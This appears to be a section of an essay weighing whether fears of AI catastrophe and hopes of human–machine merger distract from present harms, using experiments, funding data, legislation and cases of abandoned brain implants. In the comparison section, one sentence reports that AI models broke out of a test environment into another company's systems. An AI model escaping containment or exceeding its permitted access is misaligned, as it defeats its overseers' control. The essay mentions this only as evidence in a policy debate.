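In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the futures that technology billionaires describe, including Kurzweil's singularity, are implausible but useful to them. Such futures make growing a company look like a moral duty and political problems look like technical ones. If a superintelligence will soon fix the climate, for instance, there seems little point in arguing about emissions today.

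Both accounts depend on the third premise, which is hard to establish. If nobody had thought of merging with AI, the investors in Merge Labs would probably have bought shares in other technology companies rather than paid for home care. The hope of merger has also led people to fund work on a present problem, since the main beneficiaries of Neuralink so far are paralysed people.

The source of the money can still influence which patients benefit. Attiah and Farah (2014) ask in *Minds, motherboards, and money* whether companies will develop BCIs only for the most profitable uses and neglect people with rarer conditions. A company that hopes to sell to healthy people has some reason to neglect these patients.

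### Law

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the editorial's complaint that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The editors also thought that talk of doomsday let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

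1. Talk of a future catastrophe makes the heads of AI companies look like indispensable experts.
2. They use this standing to direct lawmakers towards future systems and to argue for regulating themselves.
3. Lawmakers then do less about bias, misinformation and violations of privacy.
4. Therefore, talk of catastrophe shapes the law in favour of AI companies.

Gebru has made a similar charge, noting that some people who warn about AI also invest heavily in it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that the largest firms escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. He also dismissed the feared machines as a fantasy, because human researchers had made every major advance in AI. That argument is now weak, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. His concern about corporate power does not depend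 on that argument, and more capable AI makes the concern stronger.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into four alleged effects: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for it. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and that the boom led to the warnings. Executives had influence over policy long before anyone warned of an AI catastrophe, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

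This last comparison is not decisive, because a large company can gain from strict rules if its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some choices involve a trade-off. Removing bias from training data, for example, helps with a present harm but might do little to control a superintelligence. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI.

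The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organizations change slowly. They warn that policies designed for superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, could concentrate power and make society less resilient. On this view, the wrong picture of the future leads to harmful laws even if lawmakers have time for every problem. Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument, but in 2025 he said he had been wrong, both about individual opinion and about campaigns to influence policy.

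### Nordmann's "if and then"

The prospect could also misdirect ethics without affecting any budget or law. Nordmann (2007) makes this case in *If and Then*, and his main examples include devices that join brains to machines. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was responding to debates about nanotechnology, in which ethicists had begun to discuss immortality and mind-reading machines.

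1. Ethicists have a limited amount of time and concern.
2. They spend much of it on technologies that may never exist, because they treat a conditional statement about the future as a fact.
3. Meanwhile they neglect technologies that are already changing people's lives.
4. Therefore, speculation misdirects ethics.

The second premise is the original part of the argument. Someone might say that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's minds, so society must protect the privacy of thought now. The "if" admits that the device may never exist, but the conclusion assumes that it is coming. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

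The conclusion depends on both the conditional and evidence that the device is likely enough, and close enough, for work on it to be worth starting now. Showing that the device is physically possible is not enough, because engineers can build only some of what the laws of nature allow.

Nordmann describes several ways of hiding the gap. One is to extend an exponential curve, and he singles out Kurzweil's graphs. Another is to treat all technology as alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, for example, called farming, plumbing and clothes attempts to "transcend our nature", which makes a brain upgrade seem like the next small step. Nordmann answers that a lever or glasses help a limited body to manage in the world, whereas enhancement enthusiasts want to remove the limits. A third way is to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics must show that a technology will not arrive.

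He contrasts all this with climate change, where scientists first established that the warming was real and governments then discussed how to slow it.

His best example of a misused curve is about BCIs. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, users could spell at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or five letters, a few years later, and with "a similar rate of progress" BCIs might match natural speech by 2020. That date does not follow from the figures. The rate had grown twentyfold in about four years, and at that pace it would have passed speech by about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, users would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020.

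Progress since then supports both sides. The man with ALS speaks through his implant at less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, but much faster than five letters a minute. Nordmann also doubted that faster spelling would lead to the communication of thoughts, because a thought has meaning and nobody had shown that meanings are located in an individual brain. That doubt is still reasonable, since the man's decoder works from his attempts to move his mouth.

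Nordmann wanted ethicists to study deep brain stimulation, which he saw as a present problem. It relieves tremor and severe depression when switched on, but it can also affect mood, and he compared it to performing "very small lobotomies". This example is less clear than he suggested, and he may have exaggerated the problem. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, agrees that the issue deserves study, but reports that unwanted psychological changes seem to be rare in current use. Some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder say that the treatment makes them more themselves.

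Ethicists also have their own reasons to focus on the future. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) note that stressing a technology's novelty helps to attract funding, and warn that the ethics of quantum technology could repeat the mistakes of nanoethics.

Nordmann thinks imagined futures are useful for asking people what body and mind they would choose, as long as nobody mistakes the answers for forecasts. When an inventor promises a new kind of human being, Nordmann wants ethicists to ask how credible the promise is and what problem it would solve.

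He was less successful with AI. He criticized Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption" that could turn out false, and compared this reasoning to creationists' tactics. Twenty years later, Bostrom's cautious statement looks right. Much the same reasoning led to good advice about AI and poor advice about mind-reading machines, so the form of an argument can't show which futures deserve attention. Only evidence about each technology could have distinguished the two cases.

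### Is speculation worth the time?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether or not a scenario is speculative. Sometimes that will mean studying an unlikely event because its consequences would be terrible. She also argued that scientific progress would have no ethical guidance if ethicists discussed only what already exists.

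Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that defenders of speculation forget that it takes time from other work. They argued that ethicists who study the privacy of thoughts have less time to study mood changes in patients, or how remote monitoring alters the relationship between patients and doctors. Roache can accept this, since her own rule requires ethicists to compare the uses of their time. The disagreement is then about how likely and how important each problem is, and how much ethicists can achieve by starting early.

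Hansson is more critical of Roache's appeal to unlikely disasters. Her example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. He calls this a "mere possibility argument" and points out that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Any new medicine might have an undiscovered lethal side effect, but refusing to develop it might also lead to deaths. Interest groups also tend to publicize only the possibilities that suit them.

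Scientists can often dismiss such fears. Particles from space with at least as much energy as those in the collider hit the Earth all the time without destroying it. In 1969 a scientist warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, could convert all the world's water and end life on Earth, but chemists soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson still thinks some mere possibilities should be taken seriously. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly made pistol to his head as a joke, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, because stopping him takes no real effort, unlike years of expert work.

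The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation if writers examine how much they know about the future they describe. But he would call it explorative philosophy, a way of understanding people and their ideas of the future, rather than applied ethics.

Speculation may also prepare people for later decisions. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that it can reveal values and questions that would otherwise be missed. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* suggests that it can supply research questions and concepts before a technology arrives. One test is the privacy of inner speech, which was a speculative concern in 2007. By 2025, researchers could decode some inner speech and were building a mental password into their decoder. Early debate may have alerted them to the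 problem, but they could design the safeguard only once they knew what the signals looked like, so following Nordmann's advice to wait would have done little harm in this case.

### Low-probability disasters

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticizes the *Nature* editorial with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If preparing for a risk would cost c and fully prevent a loss of L, preparation is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

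p > c / L.

Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its rockets, but managers overruled them. With AI, eight billion lives might be at stake. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Even that small a chance of a disaster that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of 800 lives.

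Someone who wants society to prepare for a catastrophe therefore has to show only that it is a serious possibility, while someone who wants to dismiss it has to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, given that leading AI researchers disagreed with them.

A well-known objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI, but it makes his argument depend on expert judgement as well as on the size of the disaster. His argument is also for taking a risk seriously, which does not require neglecting others. Price wants the same institutions to deal with near and distant risks, because decisions made now limit later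 choices.

His rule supports the hope of merger much less strongly, because people who miss a benefit can often have it later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

### The cost of delay

Kurzweil answers that people who die in the meantime cannot benefit later. If technology could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, each year of delay would result in tens of millions of deaths. Nordmann discusses a similar argument from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing. In its most extreme form, the argument implies that anyone who questions the research is an accomplice to murder.

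Nordmann regards this as a clear case of "if and then". If a cure for ageing existed, withholding it would be a grave wrong, but nobody is withholding one. What matters is how much difference extra effort would make. If it has a probability p of bringing a treatment forward by t years, and the treatment would save N lives a year, the expected benefit is

p × t × N.

Research with a 1% chance of making a treatment available one year sooner would save an expected 100,000 lives if the treatment saved ten million lives a year. A small chance can therefore justify research. But people also die when action on present problems is delayed. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a programme with a 50% chance of preventing half of those deaths for one year would save an expected 150,000 lives.

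The argument also supports medical research much more than merger. A link between the cortex and the cloud would not stop a heart attack, and a backup would not keep the original person alive if Kurzweil is right about You 2.

### Hope of merger and fear of AI

The table applies each version of the distraction claim to the two prospects.

| What the prospect is said to distort | Hope of merger | Fear of catastrophic AI |
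|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Could make dependence on AI look like progress | Could make people more careful with today's AI |
| Money and expert time | Pays for implants that also help patients | Pays for safety research, some of which improves current models |
| Law | Could favour companies that want to sell implants to healthy people | Could favour large AI companies, or lead to stricter rules for them |
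| Ethics | Concerns a device that nobody has built | Concerns future versions of systems that exist |

The most important difference is in the last row. AI models have already broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, so people who worry about more capable models are extrapolating from a problem that developers have seen. But no one has added a working piece of artificial cortex to a human brain. A person can therefore reject speculation about merger as premature and still take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

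### An ethics committee with ten meetings

Suppose a national ethics committee meets ten times a year and has two subjects to discuss: brain enhancement for healthy people and the safety of implants in patients. The distraction claim is true in this case, because each meeting about one subject leaves one fewer for the other.

The committee could easily spend the year on implant safety. It would have to consider who pays to remove a failed device, whether participants may keep a working one after a trial, and who owns the recordings from their brains. These questions are urgent for people who already have implants. More than 350 blind people had artificial retinas made by the American company Second Sight when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them, and some could no longer get repairs. Attiah and Farah point out that a society gets only one chance to make its current decisions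 well, and that these decisions, including who funds the research, will influence which enhancements companies later offer.

Even so, enhancement may deserve some time. Suppose the first meeting on implant safety is worth eight times as much as the first on enhancement. If each further meeting on a subject is worth half as much as the one before, the best plan gives safety six or seven of the ten meetings and enhancement the rest. If each is worth only 10% less, safety should get all ten. The right division depends on which subject matters more and how quickly the committee runs out of useful things to say.

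Some meetings could address both present problems and the prospect of merger by discussing rules on long-term device repairs, access to brain recordings and protection against hackers. These rules would help today's patients and also apply to healthy customers. A debate about whether a person with a millionfold larger mind is still human would not help either group soon.

A sensible committee would spend nine meetings on implants and one on enhancement. In the nine, it would choose these shared questions where it could. In the other, it would check the evidence and agree on what would justify more time, such as a company's application to test a cortical implant in healthy volunteers. Waiting for such a sign carries little risk because the trial would take years. A committee responsible for AI could not count on as much warning, since new models can gain dangerous abilities within months.

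## What the evidence on attention, money and law shows

The ethics committee had a fixed number of meetings, so time spent on one subject left less for the other. But the public can become more worried about AI in general, foundations can enlarge their budgets, and parliaments can pass more than one law. Only measurement can show whether one subject distracts from another in these cases. Researchers have mainly studied whether the fear of an AI catastrophe is a distraction, and have hardly studied the hope of merging with machines.

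### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and nobody took part twice.

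They divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

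Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, those who had read about extinction should have given present harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines raised or lowered the average rating, in points.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
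|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

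An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing present harms. One result from the second study fits the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. People in the third study also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

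Asking people to rate bias or job losses reminds them that these problems exist, so the experiments cannot detect whether readers ordinarily lose sight of a problem because the front page is about something else. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

No participant in the experiments read a promise that humans and machines would merge, so whether such promises make people less worried about depending on AI remains untested. The results also concern individual opinion, not what institutions do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

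### What the public and the press notice

Warnings of extinction may not hold enough attention to displace other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

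Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, coming last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to do badly, although the result supports the change of strategy they recommend.

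A forced choice like this shows only which themes people prefer. A theme can rank last of six and still worry most people, and in several polls around 60% of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But this concern has not led many of them to look into the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low since 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in late August 2025, after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots, so people turned to the subject in response to a present harm rather than earlier warnings of catastrophe.

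An earlier count of searches, from late 2023, supports the same conclusion, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it when they argue that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Searches for most of the best-known critics of present-day AI stayed level or rose after spring 2023, when warnings of extinction were most prominent. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer searches about copyright. Both associations were modest, and a third factor could explain either.

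Newspapers have also written mostly about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered social harms such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental harm in 1.9%.

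Of the subjects here, critics could say that extinction has crowded out only the environment, which received about a quarter as much coverage. But both shares are small, and the other 90% of articles left plenty of room for environmental coverage. The count also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that coverage of almost every kind of AI risk varies by country, so distraction might occur in one country's press and not in another's.

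### Research papers and grants

Papers on AI's present harms have increased alongside papers on AI safety, which is not what we would expect if fear of catastrophe were drawing researchers away from those harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7% of the total.

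Ethics research therefore did not shrink. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5% of all papers to about 12%, so safety's gain in share came from other kinds of AI research. Critics can still argue that ethics would have grown faster without the growth in safety. At the seven general conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics and society, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025.

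Silva objects mainly to what the safety field leaves out. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which usually place social bias under ethics. But Silva also found papers showing that safety measures such as toxic-language filters can harm speakers of African American English, and researchers had published these papers as ethics too.

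Little of the safety research focused on catastrophe. Only 28 of the papers were mainly about keeping control of AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave, and all of this work can help with present problems.

Grants are much less balanced. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, says that many of its figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the table below, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

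| Donor to AI safety | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

These four expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, although the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* may count some grants twice. For comparison, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten foundations will together spend an average of $100 million a year on subjects such as work, democracy and education. Their first $18 million of grants, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*, pays for public education about AI, journalism and help for communities that want a say in how AI develops.

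Humanity AI is only one programme, and governments and universities also pay for work on present harms. A large sum for one cause does not prove that the money was diverted from another. The foundations behind Humanity AI were unlikely to spend the money on the risks of runaway AI, and at least one of them, the Ford Foundation, gave more to critics of present-day AI after warnings of extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

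Coefficient Giving would be a better test because it also funds global health programmes. A million dollars it gives to AI safety could have bought malaria nets instead, unless its backers provided the money specifically for AI. Its totals for AI safety alone are not enough to tell whether they did.

Spending on a distant risk can also be a mistake even if it takes no attention or money away from present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, and argues that so much concern needs an equally strong argument to support it.

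### Summits and laws

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reach the opposite conclusion from Hoes and Gilardi. They describe a "visibility gap" between real harms and speculative risks, and blame it on international efforts such as the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many present harms, but it did not measure how much attention officials gave to them.

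The summit's programme gives them some support. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies and governments do address the harms.

American federal documents show how much attention one government gave to each risk. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They used a language model to classify the documents, then counted how many mentioned each risk and how many set out detailed measures.

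| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Privacy appears in almost five times as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals. Environmental harm and worse jobs receive little attention, but so does AI that pursues its own goals, so it can hardly have crowded them out. Hung and colleagues suggest that governments neglect these subjects because people disagree about them and no single body is clearly responsible. The figures exclude general laws on employment or pollution, and failed bills count as much as those that passed.

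Dangerous capabilities, however, appear in more documents than discrimination does. This might be a sign of distraction, but the category also includes things current models can already do, such as break into computer systems.

California has legislated on both near and distant risks. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. In 2025 he signed laws on both catastrophic risks and companion chatbots. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

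### Patients with unsupported implants

All of this evidence concerns the fear of AI. Brain implants are a better test of whether the hope of merger is a distraction. If it is, talk of enhancing healthy people should draw attention away from the problems of patients who already have implants.

Second Sight's retinal implant, the Argus II, let blind people see patches of light and cost about $150,000, excluding surgery. The company stopped making it in 2019 to concentrate on Orion, an implant for the visual cortex, and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. Some users had to look for second-hand parts. One user's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but could not find out from the company whether it was safe.

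This was a kind of distraction, because the company turned from a device that people already had to a more ambitious one, Orion. But Orion was also a treatment for blindness, and a company can neglect its existing patients in favour of future ones without any talk of merging humans and machines.

Other firms have left patients in similar trouble. Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019 after more than 700 people had received one. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had to have her implant removed after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The implant warned her of seizures, and she and her husband had offered to buy it. These medical companies had few customers and high costs, which is enough to explain why they failed.

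Nobody is clearly responsible for paying when an implant breaks or its maker closes. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, sponsors are supposed to arrange post-trial care before a trial begins, but the code is not law. American regulators generally do not require sponsors to maintain an implant after a trial or pay to remove it. Insurers may cover removal if the implant endangers the patient, but are less likely to pay to replace an experimental device. One solution would be to make companies pay into a repair and removal fund before the first operation. That would be much easier to arrange now, while Neuralink has a few dozen participants, than after thousands of people have implants.

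### Laws on brain data

Lawmakers have done far more about brain recordings than about repairs. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete recordings that Guido Girardi, a former senator, had made with one of its headsets.

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers data from nerves throughout the body, but only if someone uses or intends to use it to identify a person, while Connecticut's covers only data from the central nervous system. These state laws mainly cover consumer products and largely exempt medical records and research data that come under other rules, so they do little to protect people in implant trials.

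In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. In it, they asked governments to protect mental privacy, warned against monitoring employees' brains and advised against non-medical use of the technology by children.

Talk of enhancement probably hastened these laws. Girardi promoted Chile's amendment with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who campaigns for five "neurorights", including fair access to mental augmentation. Yuste's Neurorights Foundation then supported the laws in Colorado and California. Concern about future mind-reading also led the foundation to examine headsets already on sale. In 2024 it reviewed 30 companies that sell brain-reading devices to consumers and found that 29 put no meaningful limits on their own access to the data.

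None of these laws makes a company repair an implant or pay for its removal. A critic could blame distraction, since lawmakers protected thoughts that devices can barely read but did nothing about devices that had stopped working. Lawmakers might have neglected patients with abandoned implants anyway, because these patients are few and scattered and companies would have to pay to help them. The case for distraction would be stronger with evidence that lawmakers dropped a proposal on repairs to make time for enhancement.

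### Which forms of the claim have support

| Form of the claim | Fear of AI catastrophe | Hope of merger |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Mostly against: warnings did not reliably reduce concern about present harms | None: no experiment has tested promises of merger |
| Money and expert time | Mixed: ethics kept its share of research, but safety grants have grown very fast | Little: Second Sight moved money between two treatments |
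| Law | Mixed: some support from the 2023 summit, but not from American lawmaking | Against for brain data; unclear for repairs |
| Ethics | None: no measure of how ethicists divide their time | Little: campaigners gave augmentation a place among five rights, but also exposed a present problem |

The claim about money most needs a better test, because the sums are growing quickly. Researchers could check whether donors that fund both AI safety and present problems spent less on present problems as their spending on safety rose. For implants, they could compare what companies spend on new devices with what they set aside for people who already have older ones.
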